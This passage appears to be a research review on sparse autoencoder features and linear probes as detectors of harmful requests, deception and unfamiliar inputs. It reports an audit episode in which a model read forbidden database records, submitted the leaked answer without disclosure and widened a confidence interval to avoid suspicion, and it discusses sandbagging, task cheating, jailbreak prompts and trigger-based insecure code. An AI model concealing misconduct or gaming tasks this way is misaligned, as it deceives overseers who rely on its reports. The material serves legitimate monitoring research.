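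This is weak evidence. Out of thousands of features, many will match refusal in English by chance, and these should lose or even reverse that association in other languages without changing in meaning. The labels may also be wrong, because the judge model was given only the first 30 tokens of each reply. One reader pointed out that a Japanese refusal may begin with polite phrases, so the refusal itself could come after those tokens.

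### Why do the studies disagree?

Goodfire offers four explanations for its unusual result. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Its SAE had only eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions, while most earlier ones had about 32 times as many. Wider dictionaries may split concepts into pieces that generalize badly. Its classifiers labeled single tokens instead of whole prompts. Finally, much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support.

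The type of label probably matters. A phone number is a short, local pattern that an SAE is likely to have a feature for, whereas harmful intent can depend on the whole prompt. The role of language is less clear. Even without a shift, Goodfire's SAE classifiers did better than those on raw activations for Japanese and mixed data, but not for English alone, so unfamiliar inputs don't explain all of their advantage. The detectors had also seen Japanese in training, while Kantamneni and colleagues' probes had to transfer from English to a language absent from their training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE width made little difference, but they measured this on familiar data.

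Goodfire's first explanation is about the size of the shift, but it would make more sense if it were about how badly the linear probe fails. Features can outperform the linear probe only where it leaves room for improvement, and DeepMind's near-perfect probe is not typical. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for high-stakes conversations scored 0.89 to almost 1 on familiar data, and each lost 0.20–0.28 on a new dataset.

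A probe with a good AUROC can still misclassify prompts, because AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks them, not which threshold separates harmful from harmless. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset didn't suit another, and that probes for harmful requests flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

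The closest thing to a replication of DeepMind's experiment got opposite results on two models, so differences in experimental design can't explain all the disagreement between studies. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of ordinary prompts, harmful requests and attempts to manipulate a model. Fomin trained detectors on all the datasets but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. On left-out datasets it scored 0.912, and a probe on SAE features scored only 0.838. With the same datasets and procedure on Gemma 3 27B, however, the SAE probe classified 76.2% of prompts correctly and the linear probe 68.3%.

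Even for Llama, the SAE probe was more accurate than the linear probe on nine of the 17 datasets for which Fomin reports results (two of the 18 were merged). Its average accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower, but 5.3 of those points come from one large dataset with malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, where it got 26.1% right and the linear probe got 63.1%. The gap isn't due to the SAE reading an earlier layer, because a linear probe on that layer did slightly better than the one on the later layer.

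| Study | Concept | Shift | Did features do better under the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful requests | New sources and disguises | No |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Eight varied concepts | Translation, altered names, harder examples | Usually not |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Answerable questions | Other kinds of questions | Sometimes |
| Goodfire | Personal information | From synthetic to real messages | Yes |
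| Gallifant and colleagues | Toxic text | Other languages | Highest scores, but inconsistent |
| Fomin, Llama 3.1 8B | Malicious prompts | Datasets left out of training | No |
| Fomin, Gemma 3 27B | Malicious prompts | Datasets left out of training | Yes |

The published results don't support a general rule for choosing between dictionary features and linear probes, so anyone who wants to use features as detectors would have to compare the two on their own model and on data from several sources.

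### Choosing features that generalize

Researchers originally argued that sparse probes would ignore accidental patterns. Whether they do depends on how the features are chosen, and features chosen using training examples can easily reflect such patterns. In Kantamneni and colleagues' task of distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, a feature active mainly on periods and other punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a period, and the human texts more often ended with a space.

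Fomin looked for such shortcuts by leaving out one dataset at a time and checking how much each feature's weight in the classifier changed. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma lost more than half their weight or changed sign. SAE features also predicted which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the raw activations of the same layer. So the SAE made accidental differences between datasets easier to detect, as in the example with the question feature. Removing the shortcuts hardly changed the results, though, because other features carried much the same information.

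Choosing features by their descriptions helps somewhat. For three tasks on which SAE probes generalized badly, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted inputs by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. A relevant feature can still fail on new inputs, as the feature for living rooms did.

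The best support for the original argument comes from an experiment that didn't use SAE probes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognize deception in role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on three other kinds of deception, two involving insider trading and one in which the model deliberately performs badly. The AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606.

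Yoo and Skapars then described the training activations by their 100 main directions of variation. Probes trained on labeled examples of the new kinds of deception scored 0.87–0.95 with these directions, so the activations contained the information and the original probes had learned the wrong combination. Next, they had a language model read the examples at both extremes of each direction and judge whether the contrast would carry over to other situations. Using only the 19 top-rated directions, and no examples from the new tasks, raised a probe's score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading task, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberately bad performance.

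At least on this model and training set, a small set of directions chosen for their meaning can therefore generalize better than the full activation, even if they don't come from a sparse dictionary.

### What does a failed detector show?

A sparse probe can fail to detect a concept even when the SAE has kept most of the information about it. In DeepMind's experiment, a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction still scored about 0.95 on shifted prompts, so the SAE had kept most, though not all, of the information about harmful intent. If missing information fully explained the sparse probe's failure, the probe on the reconstruction should have failed as badly.

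Image results also suggest that features can make information harder to read. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a linear classifier using the original representation sorted images into ten classes with an F1 score of 0.998, a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

The best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 and 0.752, depending on the type of SAE. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two methods used labels differently and the linear classifier was scored on its training images.

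A detector can also fail when the dictionary is complete. Suppose a model represents five kinds of harmful request with overlapping directions. Each direction has 0.8 in an activation entry shared by all five and 0.6 in an entry of its own, and harmless prompts have zeros in all these entries. An SAE with one feature for each kind can reconstruct every activation perfectly. If the training prompts cover only four kinds, a sparse probe learns weights for those four features and gives the fifth kind a score of 0, the same as a harmless prompt. A linear probe on the activations, with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives the four familiar kinds a score of 1, relies mostly on the shared entry and gives the fifth kind a score of 0.88. The sparse probe fails because the SAE has split harmfulness into a separate feature for each kind, even though every feature is correct.

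The model may also not use the concept as a single unit. People decide what counts as harmful, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not match any simple combination of the model's own concepts. The linear probe's success doesn't show that the model uses a single concept of harm, because a probe can add up many concepts that the model never combines. Answerability may not be a single concept in the model either. If a model checks for famous names in one setting and for undefined variables in another, a faithful dictionary would have a feature for each check and no general feature for answerability.

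A feature that fails to detect a harmful request may sometimes still explain the model's behavior correctly. In the refusal experiment with Qwen, removing one feature of the chat SAE prevented many refusals, so that feature affected the model's behavior. A feature like this one might stay inactive when a disguised request leads a model to comply. That would be a miss by DeepMind's labels, since the request is still harmful, but the feature's inactivity would correctly explain why the model didn't refuse.

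Conversely, a feature that reliably detects a concept in many settings may have little effect on what the model does. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that start a translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, more than 20 features were frequently active whatever the languages of the prompt, source text and translation. Nearly all of them had small or inconsistent effects when strengthened or removed during translation. Only one feature in each model consistently improved translations when strengthened and made them worse when removed, across 23 combinations of languages.

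## What do dictionaries leave out, and can that warn of unfamiliar inputs?

A dictionary leaves some reconstruction error even on familiar text, and researchers can compute this error for any input without labels. If a dictionary fits familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, an auditor could treat a large error as a warning not to trust the features on that input. The auditor would have to distinguish such an error from the error that is always present, so it helps to know what the latter consists of.

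### What is in the error?

Gao and colleagues found that the error shrinks as dictionaries grow, but toward a level above zero. If the trend continues, no dictionary of this kind will be complete, however large. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error by running public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations from the Pile. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text because those are easier to reconstruct.

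For each SAE, they fitted a matrix B so that Bx is as close as possible to the SAE's error on the activation x. They call Bx the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error.

The three-dimensional example from the start shows why this distinction is useful. With two features, the error on an activation (a, b, c) is always (0, 0, c), and a matrix that keeps only the third entry computes it exactly. A missing direction therefore leaves a linear error. The false "legal citations" feature makes part of the error nonlinear. On activations of the form (2, 1, c), it stays off until c exceeds 0.75 and then changes the reconstruction more as c grows, and no matrix can reproduce that threshold exactly.

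Across the real SAEs, the linear part explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance. The error's size was easier to predict. In all but the first and last few layers, a weighted sum of the activation's entries explained roughly 80–95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

At a fixed L0, larger SAEs had less linear error. The nonlinear error stayed about the same in the middle layers, even between SAEs of very different sizes, and fell somewhat in other layers. Engels and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs learn more of the missing directions, while most of the nonlinear error comes from the SAE getting the directions and strengths of its features slightly wrong. They tested this on artificial activations built from an SAE's own features. Adding noise before the SAE mainly increased the linear error, and adding noise to its output mainly increased the nonlinear error. The interpretation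 is tentative because a similar test with random directions didn't work as expected.

New SAEs trained on the two parts of one SAE's error left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part, so the nonlinear part is slightly harder to learn. Replacing the encoder with a search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

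Both parts affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions on ordinary text recovered, on average, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Perhaps the most important result for designing a warning is that large SAEs poorly reconstruct mostly the same tokens as small ones. Some ordinary tokens reliably produce large errors, so a monitor with a fixed threshold would keep flagging them. Since the activation predicts the usual size of the error well, a monitor could instead flag errors larger than predicted. Engels and colleagues used only ordinary text, so their results don't show whether this would work.

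### Errors in circuit tracing

The error also limits how far researchers can trace the causes of a model's output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the main stream of activations at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with a 10-million-feature transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts.

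The match isn't better partly because the replacement itself causes a shift. Errors in early layers change the activations passed to later features, so even on familiar text, those features receive inputs unlike the ones they were trained on.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the error back at every layer and token when they explain the output on a single prompt. The replacement then gives exactly the original output, but only because they have put in whatever was missing. They draw the result as a graph in which each active feature is a node, with arrows from whatever activates it and to whatever it affects. Each error is also a node, but it has only outgoing arrows and no interpretation, so the explanation stops wherever a chain of causes leads back to one.

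These errors are substantial. The normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and, even with 30 million features, 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the errors account for. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted toward important nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt.

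The replacement score can be much lower than the completeness score. Suppose a word activates one feature, which activates a second, which produces the output, and 20% of the input at each of the three steps comes from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. In one of the paper's example graphs, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which makes the chains longer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

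In another example, a user disguises a request for a password-stealing program with scrambled spelling and random capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what activated those features. Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising because the prompt is so unlike typical ones.

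This failure comes from only one prompt, but a warning should catch failures of this kind, and this one is obvious in the graph. Error nodes at least mark where an explanation is missing, whereas a feature that is active by mistake looks like any other node and has a plausible label.

### More active features on misspelled text

*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) proposes larger reconstruction error and more active features as signs that an input is unfamiliar. The second sign requires an SAE whose number of active features (L0) can vary, so the paper uses SAEs with a sparsity penalty rather than TopK SAEs.

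It is hard to say what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. The researchers therefore trained a small model, with 25 million parameters, only on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo can't change how the rest of the word splits into tokens. They trained SAEs on the model's activations from the same stories. Then they added typos to new stories by swapping neighboring letters, replacing a letter with one close to it on the keyboard, or changing capitalization.

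More features were active as more words were altered. With a typo in every word, the number of different features active over the whole story rose by nearly 30% in one of the later layers.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model infers spurious concepts from misspelled text, but the number of different features alone doesn't establish this. A misspelled story contains letter combinations and misplaced capitals that the original doesn't, so the number could rise even if every feature were correct. Showing that the extra features are spurious would require comparing their labels with the text. The experiment also can't separate what is new to the model from what is new only to the dictionary, since both learned from the same stories.

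They found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. When they added typos to 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. On a version of the exam designed to avoid questions the model had seen in training, typos in 75% of the words lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and raised the number of active features by up to 10%. But typos could cause both changes separately, so this doesn't show that the extra features lowered accuracy.

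### The energy score

To combine the two signs, Suresh and colleagues define an energy score for an activation x with feature strengths z:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. An error twice the median adds 2 to the score. A feature of strength 1 that was active on one training example in 1,000 adds ln 999 ≈ 6.9.

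The second term is related to a standard measure of surprise, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. If each feature became active independently with probability pᵢ, the surprise of seeing exactly the current set of active features would be a constant plus ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) for each active feature. The energy score multiplies each feature's logarithm by the feature's strength.

Combining the two terms makes sense because a false feature can hide an error. In the three-dimensional example, the squared error on (2, 1, 2) was 4 with two features and 1.8 with the false "legal citations" feature. Suppose the median error is 0.5 and legal text makes up one training example in 1,000. The false feature then reduces the first term from 8 to 3.6 but adds 6.9 to the second. The total rises by 2.5, although judging by the error alone, the fit would seem to have improved.

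With a real SAE, though, the error term adds little to the score. The mean score on ordinary stories was 527.9, and a typical error contributes only about 1, although Suresh and colleagues say that their scaling puts both terms on a similar scale. When half the words had typos, the mean rose to 568.7. The error would have to grow by about 41 times its usual size to account for this increase of 40.8. Six extra features of strength 1, each seen on one training example in 1,000, would raise the score by about as much. If the published formula is the one they used, the score mostly measures which features are active and how strongly.

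Weighting by strength can also let a common feature outweigh a rare one. A feature of strength 10 that is active on a tenth of the training examples adds 10 × ln 9 ≈ 22 to the score. A feature of strength 1 that appeared once in a million examples adds only 13.8, even though it is a much better sign of an unusual input. And because the score adds up features separately, it doesn't account for new combinations of common ones, such as sarcastic medical advice.

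### How well does the score separate familiar from unfamiliar text?

Suresh and colleagues compared the energy score with two older methods that need no dictionary. One uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average, giving less weight to directions in which the data normally vary a lot. The table gives the AUROC for telling misspelled stories from ordinary ones.

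| Method | 20% of words with typos | 80% of words with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best in both cases, with the Mahalanobis distance close behind. Even with 20% of the words misspelled, the energy score makes many mistakes, ranking an ordinary story above a misspelled one in more than one out of six comparisons.

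An alarm also needs a threshold, and Suresh and colleagues tested several on stories with typos in 80% of the words. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean score for ordinary text caught 99.8% of the misspelled stories and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the ordinary ones. At three standard deviations, it caught 88.6% and wrongly flagged 0.2%.

Suppose a monitor checks a million texts, of which one in 1,000 is as badly misspelled as these. With the lower threshold, it flags 998 of the 1,000 misspelled texts but also about 23,000 ordinary ones, so about 4% of its alarms are correct. With the higher threshold, about 31% of its alarms are correct, but it misses 114 of the misspelled texts. Suresh and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on the kind and strength of the shift, which someone looking for an unknown problem wouldn't know in advance.

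SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different features, but Suresh and colleagues got nearly the same results with the score when they used three other seeds. A monitor based on the score would therefore depend less on the seed than one based on a few chosen features.

The energy score also seems to measure something relevant to the model. When the small model was fine-tuned on misspelled stories, its final loss was about 3% lower with high-scoring stories than with low-scoring ones. Choosing stories by entropy or Mahalanobis distance worked less well. In most layers, however, the highest-scoring stories were not always the most useful.

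### Prompts that get past a model's refusals

Misspelled stories are a test case, and safety researchers care more about prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 such prompts, and another language model judged that 4,571 had succeeded. They then used an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on chat conversations, to examine which features were active on the last token of each prompt.

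Of the 100 features most correlated with success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and failed ones 5.3. Choosing features this way can produce a gap even if none of them is related to success, because some will be more common among the successful prompts by chance. Choosing the features on one set of prompts and counting them on another avoids this problem. Suresh and colleagues describe a split into training and test prompts only for a later fine-tuning experiment, so they may well have chosen and counted the features on the same prompts.

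Luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap of 4.9. By a rough calculation, picking the best 100 of 65,536 features on this many prompts would produce a gap of at most about 1.7 if no feature were connected to success and the prompts were independent.

But even a real gap is weak evidence that the successful prompts are unfamiliar. If we instead picked the 100 features most correlated with failure, we would find more of them on the failed prompts. The total number of active features is better evidence because it requires no selection. It was also higher for the successful prompts, though this could have other causes. For example, a model may need fewer features to represent what comes next when it is about to refuse than when it is about to write a long answer in character.

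The number of extra active features is a weak warning sign. A detector based on it told successful prompts from failed ones with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing that the prompt had failed.

Suresh and colleagues also fine-tuned the model so that its features on successful prompts moved toward their average on failed ones. On new prompts, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on MMLU and no rise in refusals of harmless requests. This is good evidence that activations at this layer affect refusal. It isn't evidence that the successful prompts were unfamiliar, because pushing a model toward the activations it has when it refuses should make it refuse whether or not the prompts are unfamiliar.

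### Unfamiliar images

Image classifiers make it easier to test detection, since researchers know which classes a classifier has learned and can show it others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* trains TopK SAEs on four layers of a classifier, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The detector, SAID, uses only the SAE features, not the reconstruction error. For each class, it stores the average strength of every feature. It then uses cosine similarity to compare a new image's feature strengths with the averages for the predicted class. A low average similarity across the four layers means that the image is probably unfamiliar.

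The paper compares SAID with seven existing methods on eight sets of images whose classes are not in ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC and the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Each baseline figure is the best result among the seven methods on that measure.

| Classifier and images | SAID, AUROC | Best baseline, AUROC | SAID, missed | Best baseline, missed |
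|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, average | 0.924 | 0.894 | 26.4% | 33.9% |
| Vision transformer, handwritten digits | 0.986 | 0.947 | 3.5% | 11.0% |
| Vision transformer, classes similar to ImageNet's | 0.726 | 0.726 | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-50, average | 0.896 | 0.893 | 30.5% | 29.3% |
| ResNet-50, classes similar to ImageNet's | 0.643 | 0.725 | 84.4% | 76.2% |

SAID is clearly better on average for the vision transformer, but not for ResNet-50, an older type of network. It is very good at telling handwritten digits from ordinary photographs, but that task has little practical use. On the hardest set, whose classes resemble those in ImageNet, it misses more than four out of five images. Some of its advantage comes from using several layers rather than from the dictionary, since one baseline improved a lot when it was given the intermediate layers too.

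The features tend to be less reliable detectors on unfamiliar images. A vision-language model labeled the features, then judged whether the labels of the most active ones fitted each image. The labels fitted unfamiliar images less often, particularly in later layers.

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) examined these mistakes more closely in a vision transformer. It used photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, that the classifier mistook for plant pots. These pictures activated the features typical of plant pots, though more weakly than real plant pots did, and barely activated those typical of rose hips. When a "plant pot" feature responds to a wild plant, its label is wrong for the picture but may still describe how the model treated it, since the model classified the picture as a plant pot.

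The detector that Oh and colleagues propose uses the relative strengths of these features. Let Qᵢ be feature i's share of the total average strength of the class's main features, and Pᵢ its share on the new image. The score is

Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ),

which is zero if the shares are the same. If a class has the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a new image has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the score is about 0.23. Because only the shares matter, an image that activates all the features at half their usual strength in the same proportions also scores zero. The detector therefore discards the overall weakness that Oh and colleagues observed and relies on the flatter pattern that comes with it.

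### What an alarm leaves open

All these detectors measure how unusual an input is, but most unusual inputs are harmless. In the experiment with the small language model, the mean energy score rose by 41 points for text with typos in half the words, 30 for modern poetry and 72 for Shakespeare, so an auditor who knew only the scores would investigate Shakespeare first.

Researchers also can't tell from an alarm what the model is doing. With the two-feature dictionary, a monitor would detect the error on the activation (2, 1, 2), and researchers could confirm that the refusal depends on that error. They still wouldn't know what the missing direction represents. To find out, they would need other examples in which it is active, or a new dictionary.

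It also isn't clear that a high energy score means worse explanations, because Suresh and colleagues didn't test whether the features named in an explanation become less faithful as the score rises. The refusal experiment with Qwen suggests that the relation could be weak. When the SAE trained on web text was used on chat text, its L0 and explained variance changed only modestly, and researchers couldn't have told from either change that it lacked a good feature for refusal.

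Low reconstruction error does not prove that an input is familiar. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, warns that flexible autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs accurately.

The most worrying case for an auditor is harmful behavior on ordinary inputs. For example, a model might write insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain well-known company. Requests for code and mentions of the company are both common. If the dictionary has features for both and the model needs no unusual direction to write insecure code, the reconstruction error stays normal, the active features are all frequent ones, and the energy score does not flag the input.

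*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) is closer to this problem because it looks for anomalous behavior rather than odd-looking text. The study uses models fine-tuned to behave normally in one context ("Alice") and anomalously in another ("Bob"). It fits detectors to internal features recorded on trusted prompts, including the features of SAEs trained on the original models, and tests whether they can tell the two contexts apart. The study distinguishes improving a detector with examples of bad behavior as they turn up from catching such behavior the first time it occurs. An auditor worried about a single catastrophic action needs to catch it the first time, and can't use past failures to set the threshold.

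## Can a dictionary be adapted after the inputs or the model change?

Researchers who need a dictionary that fits unfamiliar inputs can train the old one further, add features to it or train a new one. They face the same choice whenever developers fine-tune the model, because the old dictionary describes activations that the new model may no longer produce.

### Reusing a dictionary on a fine-tuned model

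Training a new dictionary for every version of a model would take a lot of compute. In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) therefore tested how well a dictionary trained on one version works on another. They trained one SAE on Mistral-7B, a base model that only continues text, and another on the chat model its developers fine-tuned from it. Both SAEs were trained on activations from the same middle layer, using text from the Pile. The table shows how each SAE performed on both models.

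| SAE trained on | SAE used on | Active features (L0) | Explained variance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Chat model | Base model | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |

On the chat model, the base SAE added almost as little loss as the chat SAE, though it used a quarter more features and explained less of the variance. The chat SAE transferred clearly worse to the base model, but auditors will rarely need to use it that way. Results on Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar.

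These figures leave out the longest activation vectors. They make up less than 1% of the total, and in Mistral's chat model nearly all of them occur on line breaks or on the token that opens a text. Each SAE failed badly on such activations from the other model, and the errors spread to the model's later computations. Transfer also failed entirely for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights changed unusually heavily during fine-tuning. In a student project on models fine-tuned for coding and mathematics, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, SAEs transferred better when the base and fine-tuned models' activations were more similar. Researchers can measure that similarity before deciding whether to train anything.

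Most of the test text came from the Pile, whereas people give a chat model instructions. Both SAEs reconstructed activations less well on the chat model's answers to about 50 instructions than on the Pile, but the base SAE still did about as well as the chat SAE. The change of text therefore seems to have worsened reconstruction more than the change of model did. In the refusal experiment with Qwen, too, an SAE trained on the base model with chat text did better than one trained on the chat model with web text.

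To fix the failures on long activations, Kissane and colleagues trained the base SAE on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens. It reconstructed them about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with fewer active features. They didn't check whether its features were as easy to interpret. Five million tokens also contain very few examples of any rare concept that fine-tuning might have introduced.

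### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests whether old dictionaries survive this in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space. It compares three configurations:

- the original CLIP with a generic SAE
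- the adapted CLIP with the same generic SAE
- the adapted CLIP with an SAE trained on its activations for the new kind of image

The generic SAE became less reliable as the images moved away from those in ImageNet. Reconstruction error rose, and image classification from the reconstructions became less accurate. The number of active features also changed, along with which features were used and how selective they were for particular classes. Retraining the SAE recovered much of the loss. But the retrained SAE had learned from both new images and a new model, so it's unclear which of the two mattered. Training an SAE on the new images with the original CLIP would help separate their effects.

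The study also criticizes a common test of whether a feature represents one concept, which checks whether the images that activate it most strongly resemble each other. A feature that is active on nearly every satellite photograph, but most strongly on harbors, would pass because its top images all show harbors. Yet knowing that the feature is active would reveal little about a photograph. The study's own score penalizes features that are active this broadly.

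Adapting a model doesn't have to give it new concepts. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* examines methods that adapt CLIP through prompts. Concepts already in the unadapted model could account for most of the gains on common tasks, and their activity changed only slightly. In such a case, a dictionary learned before the adaptation could still contain the right features.

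*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for a language model. Prasanth K fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on instructions with LoRA, subtracted the original model's activations from the adapted model's, and reconstructed the differences with Gemma Scope SAEs. At all six layers tested, the reconstruction error was larger than the difference itself, so an output of all zeros would have been closer. New SAEs trained on such differences did much better, with errors of 34–65% of the difference's length on new text.

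This is weak evidence against reusing a dictionary, because the old SAEs were trained on whole activations and an auditor would apply them to whole activations too. Suppose a feature points along the first axis, and it outputs the activation's first entry if that entry exceeds 1 and otherwise outputs 0. If fine-tuning raises the entry from 3 to 3.5, an SAE applied to both activations captures the change exactly, but an SAE applied only to the difference captures nothing, because 0.5 is too small to turn the feature on.

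Prasanth K also reports that the new features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.07 with their closest match in the old dictionary, and compares this with an expected value of zero for random directions. Zero is the expected value for a single random pair, but the closest of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would also have a cosine similarity of about 0.07. The new features may differ from the old ones, or training may have barely moved most of them from their random starting values. The second explanation is plausible because each SAE learned its 16,384 features from only 2,000 texts.

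### Dictionaries in pre-release audits

Developers now use dictionaries in practical work on changed models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists SAE features among the practical tools of its alignment assessment, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes several investigations that relied on them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of those methods, the SAE for Mythos Preview came from a middle layer of one post-training snapshot. Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant.

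In one episode, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search query that was too broad and saw the answer, then submitted it without disclosing the leak. It also widened the confidence interval so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. Features related to avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active while the model chose the interval. No concerning features were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was an accident.

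That last inference needs a more complete dictionary than the others do. The absence of suspicious features is evidence of an accident only if the dictionary would have had a feature for the intention, whereas an active feature is some evidence of what the model is representing even if the dictionary lacks many other features. The account of the episode does not report the transcript's reconstruction error, which would at least have indicated how much the SAE missed.

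A second tool, the activation verbalizer, supported the reading of the cover-up. It is a copy of the model trained to describe an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it together with another copy that rebuilds the activation from the description. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those with other methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The descriptions don't depend on a fixed list of features. But like a dictionary, the tool learns from a sample of activations, and its training doesn't directly reward faithfulness, only reconstruction.

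Anthropic also tried to use features to explain why some misbehavior, such as cheating on tasks, became more common during post-training. This mostly failed because the causal effects of individual features often changed during training. Anthropic sometimes had more success with a simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the misbehavior. This traced some of the misbehavior to examples that had reinforced closely related behavior.

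An old dictionary can therefore reconstruct a new model's activations well even when its features no longer have the same effects, which would mislead an auditor who assumes they do. The measures that Kissane and colleagues used would not reveal this change, because none of them tests what the new model does with each feature.

Crosscoders make it easier to compare two versions of a model by learning one dictionary for both. Each entry has a direction in each model, so researchers can follow a concept that shifts or emerges during fine-tuning. The way crosscoders enforce sparsity can produce misleading results, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) try to correct in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

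### Fine-tuning a dictionary or adding to it

If the inputs have changed but the model hasn't, the simplest remedy is to continue training the old SAE on the new kind of text. Smith and colleagues compared several ways to adapt SAEs to chat. Their earlier chat SAEs were trained on web text formatted as user prompts, without the model's own replies. They fine-tuned existing SAEs on conversations and also trained new ones from scratch. In some runs, they first reset a share of the features to random values, in case the old features had become too fixed to change with further training. In others, they added to the SAE training data the prompts they had used to train their probes for harmful requests.

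Training on conversations improved the SAEs as detectors. No version was clearly better than the rest, so Smith and colleagues recommend fine-tuning an existing SAE because it is easiest. Including the probe's own prompts in the training data made no significant difference, which is discouraging because one might hope to add a missing concept to a dictionary by training it on examples. But the results were noisy and could have hidden a modest benefit.

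Fine-tuning can also improve reconstruction without adding any concepts. In 2024, a researcher fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on textbooks on single subjects, such as high-school biology, using 1 to 10 million tokens for each. The fine-tuned SAE reconstructed the textbooks better, but its encoder hardly changed. Its features were active on nearly the same text as before and would have received the same labels. Reconstruction improved because many existing directions moved slightly toward the subject.

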